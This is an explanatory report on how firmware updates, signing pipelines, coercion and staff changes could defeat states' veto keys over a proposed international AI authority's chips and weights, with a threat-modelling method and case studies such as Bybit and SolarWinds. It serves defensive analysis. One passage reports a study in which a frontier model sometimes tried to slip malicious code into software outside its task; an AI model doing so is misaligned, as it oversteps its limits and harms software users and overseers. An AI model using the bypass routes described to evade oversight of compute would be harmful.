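# How software updates and system redesign can bypass member states' veto keys over an international AI authority

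## What a veto key is and why it depends on the code that checks it

An international AI authority is a proposed body through which several states would jointly control the development of the most powerful AI systems. These systems are developed in data centres, where tens of thousands of specialised chips work together for weeks or months on a single computation called a training run. The run produces a file of numbers called the model weights, and anyone with that file and enough chips can operate the model. Some researchers have suggested that states joining such an authority should have more to rely on than votes and treaty promises. Each state would also hold a veto key, which is a secret cryptographic key. The authority's system should refuse to use its chips or weights for certain purposes without that key's signature or contribution. A state that holds a veto key is called a key-holding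 state.

No such authority exists, but there are proposals. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes security hardware for AI chips that could hold back a large training run until several states had approved it. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought, sketches a joint project of nine founding states with shared "kill switches" for the data centres and shared control over decrypting the weights. Either arrangement would give a state stronger control than a vote would. How much stronger depends mostly on things other than the key, especially the program that checks it, since that program runs on machines in someone's building and someone has the power to replace it.

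### Keys, signatures and thresholds

A key pair consists of two large numbers that a computer generates together. The owner keeps the private key secret and can share the public key with anyone. The owner uses the private key to compute a digital signature on a file. This signature is a short string of data that depends on both the key and the file's exact contents. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file but cannot use that key to produce a signature. If one character of the file changes, the check fails. In practice the owner signs the file's hash, a fixed-length fingerprint that a standard function computes from the contents.

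Guessing a private key is infeasible. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Governable AI*, a proposal for constraining AI systems by cryptographic means, calculate that if each of the world's 8 billion people contributed a 128-core, 3 GHz processor, and every core tested one key per clock cycle, finding a 256-bit key would take about 6 × 10⁴⁷ years on average. This estimate covers only exhaustive guessing. Signatures also depend on mathematical problems being hard to solve, and a large quantum computer could solve some of them, so Petrie and Aarne (2025) recommend quantum-resistant signatures in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. None of this protects a key that leaks. Still, a state that guards its private key competently has little to fear from mathematical attacks, and its main risks lie elsewhere.

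When several parties hold keys, the system needs a threshold *m*, the number of the *n* holders who must approve an action. Blocking an action then takes *n* − *m* + 1 refusals. With five states, one refusal is enough if the threshold is five, but two are needed if it is four. A single holder therefore has a veto only when *m* equals *n*, and a state that receives a key under a lower threshold should not describe it at home as a veto.

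### Firmware and the start-up chain

Firmware is low-level software that is stored on a device and controls its hardware. In an AI server, the main chip, the network card and the management controller typically each have their own firmware. Anyone who could load arbitrary firmware onto a chip could make it do anything it is physically capable of, so manufacturers restrict what a chip will load.

Devices check their software in a chain at start-up. The chip first runs a small program that the manufacturer has built permanently into the hardware. That program checks the signature on the next piece of software and starts it only if the signature is valid. The second piece checks the third in the same way, and so on up to the programs that do the useful work. Wang and colleagues describe the version common in ordinary computers, in which a dedicated security chip validates first the loader, then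 the operating system, then the application. The equivalent on AI chips is called Secure Boot, and a device that has it runs only firmware carrying the manufacturer's signature. Signing software for this purpose is called code signing. The update authority is the power to sign software that the devices will accept, whoever holds it in practice.

Some devices also have rollback protection. They keep a version number in secure memory and will not install older firmware, so an attacker cannot reinstall a release with a known flaw.

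A valid signature in this chain shows that the holder of a certain private key approved the program and that nobody has altered it since. It does not show what the program does, so firmware that requires five states' signatures before a training run and firmware that requires none will both load if the right party has signed them.

### One request to the example authority

In an invented example, states A to E have founded an authority that operates 100,000 AI chips. Under their agreement, all five must sign each large training run. The chips enforce this with checking code, firmware that checks for the required signatures and blocks the action if any are missing. Keyed hardware means chips and machines that run the checking code and obey it. Each chip also stores a key list, which contains the public keys that the checking code accepts and the number of signatures required. The agreement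 also lets any two of three members of the authority's staff sign a firmware update for maintenance, a clause the negotiators considered routine.

A request goes as follows.

1. The authority's operators write a file that states which chips they want to use, for how much computation and in what period. It carries a serial number, so that nobody can use the same approval twice.
2. They send the file to the five governments, and officials in each decide whether to agree.
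3. A government that agrees signs the file's hash on a device in its own custody and sends back the signature. The private key stays where it is.
4. The operators load the file and the signatures onto the chips.
5. On each chip, the checking code computes the hash afresh and goes through the signatures one by one. It skips any signer who is not on the key list and any signer it has already counted. It tests each remaining signature against the stored public key and adds one to the count if the signature is valid.
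6. If the count reaches five, the code permits the run. If the signatures run out first, it refuses.

The last two steps follow Petrie and Aarne's pseudocode for checking whether *k* of *n* parties have approved a firmware update. The pseudocode is about twenty lines long, ending in "return False", and the same test would work for training runs.

Suppose state D objects to a run and withholds its signature. The count stops at four and the chips refuse. The veto appears to D's government to have worked. But it was the program's last line, "return False", that stopped the run, and the program is stored on chips in a building that D may not control. If someone changes that line to "return True", the chips will permit every run, however few signatures come with it. A less conspicuous edit would lower the required number of signatures from five to four, or replace D's public key on the list with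 another. Petrie and Aarne themselves point out that an update could change either the authorisation logic or the list of expected signers.

In the example authority, two people can do this by signing a new version of the firmware that contains the edit. The start-up chain requires only those two signatures, so the chips load the new version. D's private key is still secret and still produces valid signatures, but the chips no longer run any instruction whose outcome depends on them. Rollback protection now works against D as well, because chips that have recorded the higher version number will not go back to the firmware that enforced the veto. A bypass is a change of this sort, after which an action can go ahead without a signature that the agreement requires. A large training run was supposed to need all five signatures, but two of the three firmware signers could remove that requirement.

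The five states could agree that firmware updates need their signatures too. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers devices that accept only updates signed by all or a large fraction of the participants. This would close the route through the two staff members, but the veto would still depend on code. A program on the chip checks the update signatures, another program checks that one, and so on down to the program that the manufacturer built into the hardware. The veto can also fail without a signed update. Petrie and Aarne report that on chips without suitable protection, an attacker with physical access can disturb the voltage during a signature check so that a bad signature passes. There are common defences, such as repeating the check several times, but a state has to find out whether its chips have them.

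### Key shares and encrypted weights

All the keys described so far have been authorising keys. With these, the chips already have everything the run requires, and only the checking code stops them from carrying it out. A veto key can also work by withholding information. The authority encrypts a file, typically the weights of a finished model, and splits the decryption key into key shares, one for each member state. The states can rebuild the key only by combining a set number of shares.

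Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the note, suggests a method called Shamir's Secret Sharing. The mathematics is short. Let the secret be a number *s*, and let any *m* of *n* holders be able to rebuild it. Whoever sets up the scheme picks random coefficients and forms the polynomial

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₘ₋₁xᵐ⁻¹

Holder 1 receives the value f(1), holder 2 receives f(2), and so on. A polynomial of this degree is fixed by any *m* of its points, so *m* holders who pool their shares can work out f(0), which is *s*. With only *m* − 1 points, every possible value of *s* fits equally well, and the holders have learned nothing. For a two-of-three split the polynomial is a straight line. If *s* is 7 and the slope is 4, the shares are 11, 15 and 19. Any two of them give the slope and lead back to 7, while a holder who has only the 11 can draw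 a line from it to any starting value. (Real systems do the arithmetic modulo a large prime number, since otherwise the size of a share would give something away.)

New firmware can skip a check, but it cannot compute a key share held in another country. If decryption needs all five shares and D keeps its own at home, the encrypted file is useless without D's share, whatever software a machine runs. A key share in the weights would therefore stop the two staff members of the example authority, whom the authorising key failed to stop.

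The veto holds only while the weights stay encrypted. In ordinary practice chips cannot compute with encrypted weights, so to use the model the states must combine their shares and decrypt the file in some machine's memory. An operator who controls that machine can keep the decrypted weights, or the rebuilt key, and run the model again without asking anyone. Finding such copies is a separate and difficult problem. Petrie and Aarne describe the same weakness in chips that cannot work without a piece of encrypted firmware. They observe that a sophisticated adversary would need to obtain the firmware only once to unlock all its devices, perhaps from a single rogue employee of the manufacturer.

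Model weights are unencrypted when they are first produced, in the data centre that trains them. Key shares protect nothing until someone encrypts the weights, splits the key and erases the unencrypted copies. An update to the software that splits the key could not recover the key to last year's model, but it could send the shares of next year's key to different holders, or leave a complete copy behind. Holding a share of the key to a finished model also gives a state no say over whether the authority trains another one.

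Decrypting weights only inside sealed hardware might provide both protections. Petrie and colleagues suggest something close to this, in which chips encrypt a model before it leaves them, possibly so that only specified other protected chips can decrypt it. The operator would then never handle the plain weights. But the receiving chip's firmware and enclosure would have to keep the operator from extracting them, so the state would again be relying on code.

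### What the proposals contain and what exists

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are the more developed of the two proposals. David Dalrymple devised the original concept, and the British research agency ARIA commissioned a three-part report on it, which appeared in April 2025. Each AI chip sits in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler processor, called the guarantee processor. Data and instructions pass through this processor on the way to and from the chip. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device wipes its secrets and may also disable the chip permanently. Owners could use the guarantee processor only to prove claims about their computations, such as that a model took less than a stated amount of computing to train, or it could also enforce rules. The power to set those rules could lie with anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. One possible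 rule that Petrie and colleagues list would require several states to approve large new training runs, and this is the published option most similar to the example authority.

The word "flexible" matters to a state that holds a veto key. The designers want rules that can change without a new treaty each time, and for good reasons: AI technology moves quickly, and early firmware will have bugs. They even suggest that a chip might stop working unless it receives a firmware update at regular intervals, say every three months. Petrie and Aarne add that if the designers made some part of the rules permanent and it turned out to have a security flaw, nobody could repair the flaw without the users' cooperation. But if a device is built to have its rules replaced regularly, any update could remove a veto, so the veto depends on who controls the updates.

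In April 2025, most of this was still only planned. Petrie and Aarne mention an existing prototype that takes high-resolution measurements of a chip's power use. Nvidia had released an early version of its Confidential Computing feature, which protects data during processing and can produce evidence of what software a machine has loaded. But it worked only within a single server, and Nvidia did not claim that it would withstand sophisticated physical tampering. IBM and Private Machines together sold four devices with the highest rating for tamper response under the FIPS 140 security standard, but none enclosed an AI chip. The rest was a research plan with a budget of $10 million to $100 million. If the parts proved easy to fit to existing hardware, deployment might follow in two to four years. If chipmakers had to build the mechanism into new designs, Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that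 it would take 3.7 to 7.9 years before such chips displaced the others in frontier work. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some variant is feasible but concede that early versions may have to compromise on security.

Forethought's proposal, "Intelsat for AGI", is much less detailed. It is named after the satellite organisation that member states governed, with votes in proportion to their use of the system, until its privatisation in 2001. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* sets out the parallel. AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes and host half of the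 computing capacity. Two technical safeguards would protect the other members if the United States tried to take full control of the data centres after creating AGI. The leadership of every founding member would have access to kill switches in the data centres, and, "if technically feasible", decrypting the weights would require two thirds of the founders to agree.

Two thirds of nine is six, so it would take four founders to block decryption, and none of them, including the United States, would have a veto of its own. The kill switches might give each founder more individual power, if each can use them alone, but they are weaker than a veto key in one respect. When a state withholds a signature, the chips stay idle without any further action, whereas a kill switch works only if the signal arrives and the hardware obeys it. A government that had just seized a data centre would have every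 reason to prevent this. Forethought also doubts whether the United States would accept the switches, and mentions a milder variant in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. That would presumably work best for chips on the owner's territory.

None of this has been developed into a design. The plain-English draft treaty at the end of Forethought's note has no clause on kill switches or encrypted weights, and the note's author calls it work in progress on a line of research he does not currently plan to pursue. The note also doesn't specify where the founders would decrypt the weights. Because the project would contract AI development out to one or more companies, the most likely place is a machine that a contractor operates. Once the weights had been decrypted there, the founders' key shares would protect that model only as far as the founders could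 trust the contractor.

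## Listing everything a veto depends on

In the example authority, the clause that undoes the veto is easy to find because the agreement has only two rules. A real agreement would be longer, and much of what decides whether a veto holds would be in supply contracts and staff procedures that the negotiators never saw. A key-holding state therefore needs a method for finding everything its veto depends on. Security engineers call this threat modelling. *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, sets out the usual steps. Reviewers list a system's components, including suppliers' software and administrators' tools. They list who deals with each component and what those people can do. Then they mark the boundaries that someone needs extra permission to cross, and trace how data moves across them.

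Trail of Bits, which sells such reviews, admits that clients seldom let it publish them, so there is little public evidence of how often they prevent a loss. But a review of a veto has a narrower scope than usual, because only one outcome matters.

### Working back from the action

The reviewer first writes down the action that the state wants to block. For state D, this might be a large training run starting on the authority's chips without D's approval. The reviewer then works backward, asking what has to happen just before that and what that step relies on, until they reach something that nobody can change after delivery. For each part, the reviewer records who can change it, whose consent they need, and who would notice a change.

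The table lists everything a veto depends on in the example authority. The agreement doesn't cover most of these parts, so their entries are based on assumed arrangements that a real body might plausibly have.

| Part | Who can change or use it | Whose consent they need | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen on which officials read requests | Two developers of the authority's viewing program | Nobody else's | An official who opens the request in other software |
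| Checking code | Any two of the three firmware signers | Nobody else's | A state that can compare the chips' firmware with the agreed version |
| Key list | The same two signers, or any four states replacing a lost key | Nobody else's | A state that can read the list on the chips |
| Device clock | The administrator of the time server | A manager's | An operator who compares it with another clock |
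| Other firmware, such as the network card's | Any two of the three firmware signers | Nobody else's | Probably nobody |
| Start-up code | The chip maker, before production | Its own management's | A laboratory that takes sample chips apart |
| Chip maker's recovery key | Three of the chip maker's engineers together | Its own management's | The chip maker, from its records |
| Physical connection that enforces a refusal | Technicians at the site | The site manager's | An inspector who opens the machines |

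D's consent appears nowhere in the third column.

The screen is on the list because officials cannot read a request file directly. A program turns it into text, and if that program displays one file while passing another to the signing device, officials approve something they have never seen. European payment rules address a similar problem by requiring the code that authorises a payment to be specific to the amount and the payee, so that it becomes invalid if either changes. *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (2026) proposes a stricter safeguard for cryptocurrency, in which independent signers work out the effects of the exact data they are about to sign instead of relying on a display.

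The veto depends on the clock because approvals have dates. Suppose D signed an approval for a run in March and the operators then postponed it. If the chips take the time from a server, the server's administrator could set the clock back to March when December comes and use the old approval, even if D's government has changed its mind. The serial number on the request does not prevent this, because the approval has not been used yet. Setting back the clock is still a smaller danger than new firmware, because it cannot produce a signature that D never gave.

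A veto also depends on a physical mechanism that keeps chips idle when a processor registers a refusal. In the flexHEG design, a chip cut off from its guarantee processor has nothing to work on. A cheaper design might place the checking processor beside the chip and send it a stop signal over a wire. A technician could then remove the veto by disconnecting the wire, without changing any code.

The recovery key is an assumption, but a plausible one, because a chip maker might want a way to load firmware onto chips that no longer start. Chips that accept firmware signed with such a key will accept it regardless of what the member states have agreed.

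An inventory also goes out of date. Trail of Bits advises repeating it every three to six months, and after any significant change to the system or how people operate it.

### The sufficient-groups test

After completing the inventory, the reviewer lists every route by which the run could start. For each route, the reviewer writes down the sufficient groups, meaning the groups of people who could complete it without anyone else's help. D has a real veto only if it belongs to every sufficient group on every route. Voting theorists define a veto player in the same way, as a member of every winning coalition.

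If *G* is the full list of sufficient groups, the condition is

D ∈ g for every g in G

The list needs only the smallest groups, because adding people to a group never removes D from it. If a route has several steps, its group must include enough people to complete them all. The example leaves out the operators who load files and start runs, because they take part in every route. They might refuse to start an improper run, but D could not count on that.

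Under the agreement's two rules, the list has four entries:

- {A, B, C, D, E}, who sign the run
- {staff member 1, staff member 2}, who sign new firmware
- {staff member 1, staff member 3}, who do the same
- {staff member 2, staff member 3}, who do the same

D belongs to one of the four, so it has no veto, and the smallest bypass takes two people. The states have no collective veto either, because two members of staff could make a run possible even if all five governments refused it.

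If someone misleads D's officials about what they are signing, D has signed without consenting, so the reviewer should treat D as absent. The next table applies this rule and shows what happens as the authority closes one route after another. Each row keeps the repairs from the rows above it.

| Repair | Smallest group that could still bypass D | Would the treaty text show this route? |
|---|---|---|
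| None | Any two of the three firmware signers | Yes, in the maintenance clause |
| Firmware updates also need all five states' signatures | Two developers of the viewing program | No |
| Each state examines runs and updates with its own software | Three engineers with the chip maker's recovery key | No |
| The authority buys chips whose start-up code accepts no recovery key | States A, B, C and E, by declaring D's key lost | Yes, in the rule on lost keys |
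| Nobody can replace D's key without D's consent | Technicians with enough time to rewire thousands of chips | No |

A negotiator would probably first think of requiring five signatures on updates. That fix leaves the number at two, because the viewing program's developers could still show officials a small run while the signing devices received a large one. It also requires D's officials to be able to tell what a firmware update does, or they will be approving changes to their own veto that they don't understand.

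After the last repair, bypassing the veto takes a crew days or weeks of work in a building that inspectors might visit. That would be a large improvement on needing only two signatures. The list is still incomplete, because the authority could also use chips that never had the checking code.

A lawyer who read only the treaty would find two of these five routes. To find the other three, D would need to read the release procedure for the viewing program and the contract with the chip maker, and have an engineer inspect the machines. D's leverage to demand all this is greatest before it joins.

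The number of people in a group is a rough measure of how hard they are to bring together. Two signers from rival states who work for different employers may be harder to bring together than twenty technicians who answer to one government. The reviewer should note who employs each member of a group and who can give them orders, since two staff with the same director may both act on that director's orders.

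### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves stole about $1.46 billion from a cryptocurrency wallet belonging to Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai, even though Bybit still had all its keys. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributed the theft to the North Korean government.

The wallet was a program written by a company called Safe. It ran on Ethereum, a public ledger that can also run small programs called smart contracts. As Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025) explains, the wallet paid out when three of six authorised people had signed, and it consisted of two contracts. The main contract held the money and stored the address of a separate contract, which contained the rules, including the check on signatures. This makes wallets cheaper to set up and allows the rules to change later. In the terms used here, the separate contract was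 the checking code, and changing the stored address was a software update.

Bybit's staff had scheduled a routine transfer to an online wallet that day. The signers read the request on a web page that Safe operated. The page showed the transfer they expected, but their devices received an instruction to replace the stored address with that of a contract the thieves had written. Three people approved it, and the old contract verified their signatures and carried it out. The wallet then followed the thieves' contract, which let them withdraw everything without a signature from Bybit. They finished within 13 blocks, or less than three minutes at Ethereum's usual pace.

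Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) infer in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* that the web page showed all the signers the intended transfer. The signing devices may have shown the real instruction, but in long strings of characters where a few fields differed from the expected ones. Bybit had also approved a legitimate request of similar form in January. In *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, an investigator from the analytics company Chainalysis told Communications of the ACM that the signers had approved the request without verifying its full details on the device. They may have been unable to verify them, since according to Curvegrid the basic models of one widely used device cannot display the important details of such a transaction. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026) describes a general problem in which wallets do not explain transactions in a way people can follow, and people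 approve them blindly.

Two forensic investigations traced the false page to Safe. Bybit hired the firm Sygnia, whose interim findings appear in The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025). Sygnia found the altered page code on every computer the signers had used and concluded that it came from Safe's cloud storage. The code acted only on requests from Bybit's wallet and one other address, probably the thieves' own. Sygnia found no intrusion into Bybit's systems. Safe hired another firm, Mandiant. Heise online's *Billion-dollar coup* reports Mandiant's finding that the thieves had taken over one Safe developer's access to the cloud storage, probably through malware on his laptop. Mandiant dates the alteration to 17 February and Sygnia to 19 February, both before the theft.

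Any three of Bybit's six signers could approve a transaction, which made 20 possible groups of three, and no single signer had a veto. But none of the people who knowingly took part in the theft were signers, and they needed only one developer's access. A six-of-six rule would have given every signer a veto, but it probably would not have stopped the thieves. Curvegrid presumes that the signers all used the same web page, so the thieves would have had to deceive six people through it instead of three.

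An earlier theft, of about $230 million from the Indian exchange WazirX in July 2024, supports this. WazirX's wallet required three signatures from the exchange and one from an outside custodian. The custodian belonged to every sufficient group, as D would after a successful negotiation, but the thieves still emptied the wallet. Trail of Bits counts WazirX, Bybit and a third victim, Radiant Capital, as cases in which attackers targeted people and procedures rather than flaws in the code. CertiK, another security firm, reports that in the Radiant case the signing page showed legitimate data while the devices received something else, and that neither manual review nor simulation revealed the difference.

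Bybit's experience also bears on the inventory's last column, who would notice. Sikder (2025), in *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*, reports that public web archives had saved both a clean and an altered copy of the page's code on 19 February. The evidence was available to anyone for two days, but no one raised the alarm. Two minutes after the theft, someone put clean files back. Auditors had looked elsewhere: according to *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (2026), they had reviewed the wallet contract but not the approval page. (The same study attributes the theft to phishing of Bybit's signers, which does not fit Sygnia's findings.)

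### Deceived signers and willing ones

The Bybit case is good evidence that an approval can replace the check that counts approvals while every key stays safe. It is weaker evidence about who would do this to a state, or why, because Bybit's signers did not want to give up their wallet. An AI authority's staff might know exactly what they were signing, and the agreement might allow it. They might consider the change an urgent repair, or their director might have ordered it.

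The difference affects which remedies carry over. Trail of Bits recommends that signers use dedicated computers and compare each request on a separate machine. *Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3* (2026) also criticises Bybit's lack of independent checks on what its signers were approving. Such measures would help protect D's officials from a false screen, but would not stop two firmware signers who intend the change. Other measures work against both threats. Trail of Bits suggests a delay before funds can move, and either disabling the kind of instruction that replaced Bybit's contract or making each signature valid only for one specified piece of code. *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* sends such replacements through a separate approval process, so that they cannot be hidden among ordinary withdrawals. An authority could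 similarly ensure that a signature on a training run never counts towards a firmware update.

D would find a bypass harder to detect than Bybit did. Bybit knew at once that its money was gone, and within about an hour its chief executive announced, in a post quoted by CoinGeek, that the signers' message had changed the contract's logic. Anyone could confirm this on the public ledger. A firmware update in a closed data centre would leave no missing money and no public record. The operators could keep asking for D's signature, and nothing would look different as long as D kept giving it. D would learn of the change only if it refused a run and then found out that the run had gone ahead.

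D would also have some advantages over Bybit. The thieves needed one transaction, whereas new firmware has to reach thousands of chips before a large run can start. A run takes weeks or months, so D may have time to protest while it is under way. Unlike the thieves, the other states are treaty partners with reasons to keep D in the arrangement.

D's own signing arrangements belong in the inventory as well. On 30 October 2026, Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, disclosed a theft of about $6.3 billion, more than four times the loss at Bybit. The National's *How a $6 billion hack became the world's biggest crypto theft* (2026) reports that Binance's preliminary investigation found no evidence of leaked keys and suggests that the thieves used an engineer's laptop to reach a service from which they could submit withdrawals. Computer Crime Research Center's *Binance Hit by Record $6.3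 Billion Hack* (2026) reports that the analytics firm TRM Labs thinks the thieves controlled the systems that produce signatures. Mark Karpeles, who once ran the failed exchange Mt Gox, says in *Hackers steal $6.3bn from Binance in record heist blamed on North Korea* (2026) that the attackers probably did obtain the keys to at least two wallets. Binance has promised a technical account but had not published it when the first reports appeared. If its preliminary version is right, the thieves did not need to steal the keys, because the signing system signed whatever the service sent it. A state that let a server sign routine requests, to save its officials' time, would be giving its veto to anyone who could submit a request to that server.

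## Finding out who can sign an update

In the example authority, state D knows which three staff members can sign firmware. But they sign a file that others have written and prepared. To find out who controls updates in practice, D has to follow an update from the first edit to its installation on the chip.

### The path of one update

Suppose the chips misreport their temperature and the authority's developers write a fix. Several people who have no signing key handle the fix before it reaches a chip.

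| Step | What happens | How someone there could remove D's veto |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | A developer edits the readable version of the program | Change the signature check in the same edit |
| Review | A colleague reads the edit and approves it | Let the change through |
| Build | A server translates the source code into the file that chips run | Substitute different source code during the translation |
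| Signing | Two of the three signers authorise a signature on the file's hash | Sign a file of their own |
| Distribution | Another server sends the file and its signature to the chips | Send a different file that already has a valid signature |
| Acceptance | Each chip checks the signature and version number, then installs the file | Exploit a flaw in the start-up code |

To check an update, the chip computes the hash of the file it has received and tests the signature against a stored public key. The test fails if someone changed the file after signing, but the chip will accept a file that was changed before signing, even if the signers meant to approve the original version.

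The signers may not know much about the file. A build produces long strings of machine instructions, and a signer might see only the file's name, its hash and a note about what has changed. An administrator who controls the build server could lower the required number of signatures on training runs from five to four, and both signers would approve the change believing that it corrected the temperature reading. Deceived signers, like deceived officials, have not knowingly taken part, so the smallest group that can bypass D is one administrator, even though the agreement requires two signers. Requiring all five states to sign updates would not help if they all received the same altered file and none of them could compare it with the source code.

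Whoever runs the distribution server may be able to switch off checks without signing anything. Developers often need firmware with certain checks switched off so that they can test chips in a laboratory. If they sign that version with the ordinary key, the chips in the data centre may accept it too, and the server's operator can install it. D should therefore ask for a log of every file the key has signed, including those that the authority never released.

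Even if the authority runs all these steps carefully, members can still lose control of updates in four ways. A government can order the signers to sign, a director can replace them, an intruder can alter what they sign, or a chip maker can be the only party whose signature the chips accept.

### Orders to sign

The best-known attempt to force a company to sign software began after Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015. The FBI recovered Farook's work iPhone, but it had a passcode and might erase its data after ten wrong guesses. The FBI wanted software that removed this limit and let a computer enter guesses without added delays. The phone would run such software only if Apple had signed it. On 16 February 2016, a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to provide the software.

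The legal basis was the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders they need to exercise their jurisdiction. Under a 1977 Supreme Court ruling about a telephone company, courts consider how closely a company is connected to the matter, how much the order would burden it, and whether the government needs its help.

Apple asked the court to cancel the order, arguing that Congress had never given the government this power and that a court could not use a general statute to grant it. It estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. Apple also argued that code is speech, so an order to write and sign it would violate the First Amendment, and it warned that requests for other phones would follow. The Justice Department suggested in a footnote that Apple could hand over its source code and signing key instead, which would mean less work for Apple's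 programmers.

No court settled the dispute. The day before a hearing in March, the department asked for a postponement because an outside party had offered another way into the phone. A week later it reported that it had the data and no longer needed Apple's help. In a separate drug case in New York, another magistrate judge had refused to order Apple to help unlock a phone, holding that the act did not authorize such an order.

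This should not reassure D much. Two employees of an international body might lack the money and commercial reason that Apple had to resist. Apple's argument about the burden of complying would also be weaker for an AI authority, because removing a veto could take only a one-line edit. A government with a more specific statute would not need to rely on a law from 1789.

D might also never hear of an order. Apple and the FBI argued in public, but in early 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted cloud backups. The law it used forbids recipients to disclose such orders, and the public learned of this one from the press.

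D can find out in advance who could receive an order by checking where each signer lives, who employs them, and which country the signing device is kept in. If the signers live under three different governments, no single government can compel two of them, though the government of the country where the device is kept might try to compel its custodian. Staff of international organisations often have immunity from legal process for their official acts. A contractor's staff usually would not, so moving the signing work to a contractor could expose it to a court order without any change to the treaty.

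### Changes of staff

If the signers report to the director, the director may not need a court order to get an update signed, and can wait for any signers who resist to leave. Suppose the three signers serve three-year terms and one term ends each year. A new director who fills the vacancies will have chosen two of the three within two years. Each update still needs two of the three signers' approval, but the director's appointees can now provide it without anyone having broken a rule.

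A reorganisation can be quicker. The director could move the signers into the department that operates the chips, or appoint deputies to sign at weekends. Either change might be a sensible response to delays in security fixes. But if the deputies have the same powers as the signers, an update no longer needs two of three signers, but any two from a larger group.

How easily D can see a change of signers depends on where the authority keeps its keys. If each signer has a personal key and the chips check each one, a new signer requires a new public key on the chips, which D could look for. Alternatively, the authority could keep one signing key inside a secure device, with a separate list of the staff who can use it. Replacing a signer then means changing an entry on the list. Signatures from before and after the change match the same public key, so D could examine every chip without learning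 that different people now control the firmware.

In that case the evidence is in personnel records. D could ask for notice of every appointment, including those of deputies, and for the signing device's record of who authorised each signature. Without these, D would have to rely on staff directories and organisation charts. Several new appointments shortly before a disputed training run would be reason to ask questions, but ordinary turnover could produce the same pattern.

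### Intrusions before signing

SolarWinds sold Orion, a program that organisations used to monitor their networks. Intruders, whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, got into the company's build system. According to CrowdStrike, a security firm that helped investigate, the intruders installed a program that waited for a build of Orion to begin, replaced one source file, and restored the original when the build finished. SolarWinds' developers could have read all their stored source code and found nothing wrong, and the company signed the altered product as usual.

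SolarWinds released the affected updates from March 2020, and later told the US securities regulator that fewer than 18,000 customers might have installed them. The intruders removed their program from the build servers in June. The security firm FireEye discovered the altered code in December, while investigating a break-in at the firm itself. The intruders had used only a small part of the access they had gained. The White House counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies that they had gone on to compromise.

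An inspector who visited those servers in the autumn would have been too late to see the program running, but the signed copies that customers had installed still contained the intruders' code. Even if D finds the build server clean today, it learns little about last year's firmware. To check that firmware, D would have to compare the installed file with one that someone else had built from the agreed source code.

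A bypass would probably be harder to notice than the Orion intrusion. Investigators could trace the altered Orion code because it had to contact outside servers to be useful to the intruders, but firmware that skips a signature check can work without contacting any server. Its signature, version number and release notes would all look normal, so D's best chance is to ask beforehand who administers the build servers and whether a separate team repeats each build.

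The people with access to source code may also have AI agents working for them. These agents belong on D's list too. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, found that a frontier model with its cyber safeguards disabled sometimes tried, in simulation, to slip malicious code into software outside its assigned task.

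### Who signs firmware for today's AI chips

So far the example has assumed that the authority signs its own firmware. It could not do so alone with the leading AI chips on sale today, because Nvidia and AMD each sign the firmware for their own data-centre chips. Server manufacturers typically sign the firmware for some other parts of the machine, such as the management controller. No publicly known arrangement makes these chips require a signature from a group of governments.

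If the example authority bought standard Nvidia chips, its two signers could approve a file, but the chips would load it only after Nvidia had signed it. Nvidia could sign a file that the two signers had never seen. The authority's operators would normally still have to install it, so Nvidia could not change an isolated data centre by itself. But a government with power over both Nvidia and the operators could remove the veto without involving anyone who works for the other members.

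A chip maker can lose control of its keys as well. In February 2022, intruders stole files from Nvidia that included two code-signing certificates and their keys. Both certificates had expired, but criminals still used them to sign malicious programs that some Windows computers would load. The certificates were for Windows software, not the firmware on Nvidia's chips, so the theft does not show that anyone could have altered the chips.

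To control updates itself, the authority would have to persuade a manufacturer to build the authority's public key into the chips before production and leave out the manufacturer's own. The manufacturer could then no longer repair the chips without the authority's signers, so it might refuse or charge heavily.

### The dispute over built-in controls

Some American researchers see the chip maker's control over firmware as an opportunity. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposes that exported AI chips should work only with an operating licence that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. A firmware update could add an early version of this licensing system to existing types of chip. In later chips, a security module would block operation unless both the licence and the firmware were up to date.

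CNAS presents this last feature as a way to make users install security fixes, and it would do that. But it would also take away a simple defence for a state that distrusts an update, which is to ask the operators on its territory not to install it. If the module requires the newest firmware, refusing the update means switching off the chips. The licence would give the manufacturer, or its government, a separate power to stop the authority's work, including work that all five members had approved, though it would not by itself cancel D's veto.

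Congress has taken up a narrower measure, the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, which would require exporters to show that advanced AI chips have not ended up in countries such as China. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible methods. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) notes that the act would reveal where chips are but would not provide a way to disable them.

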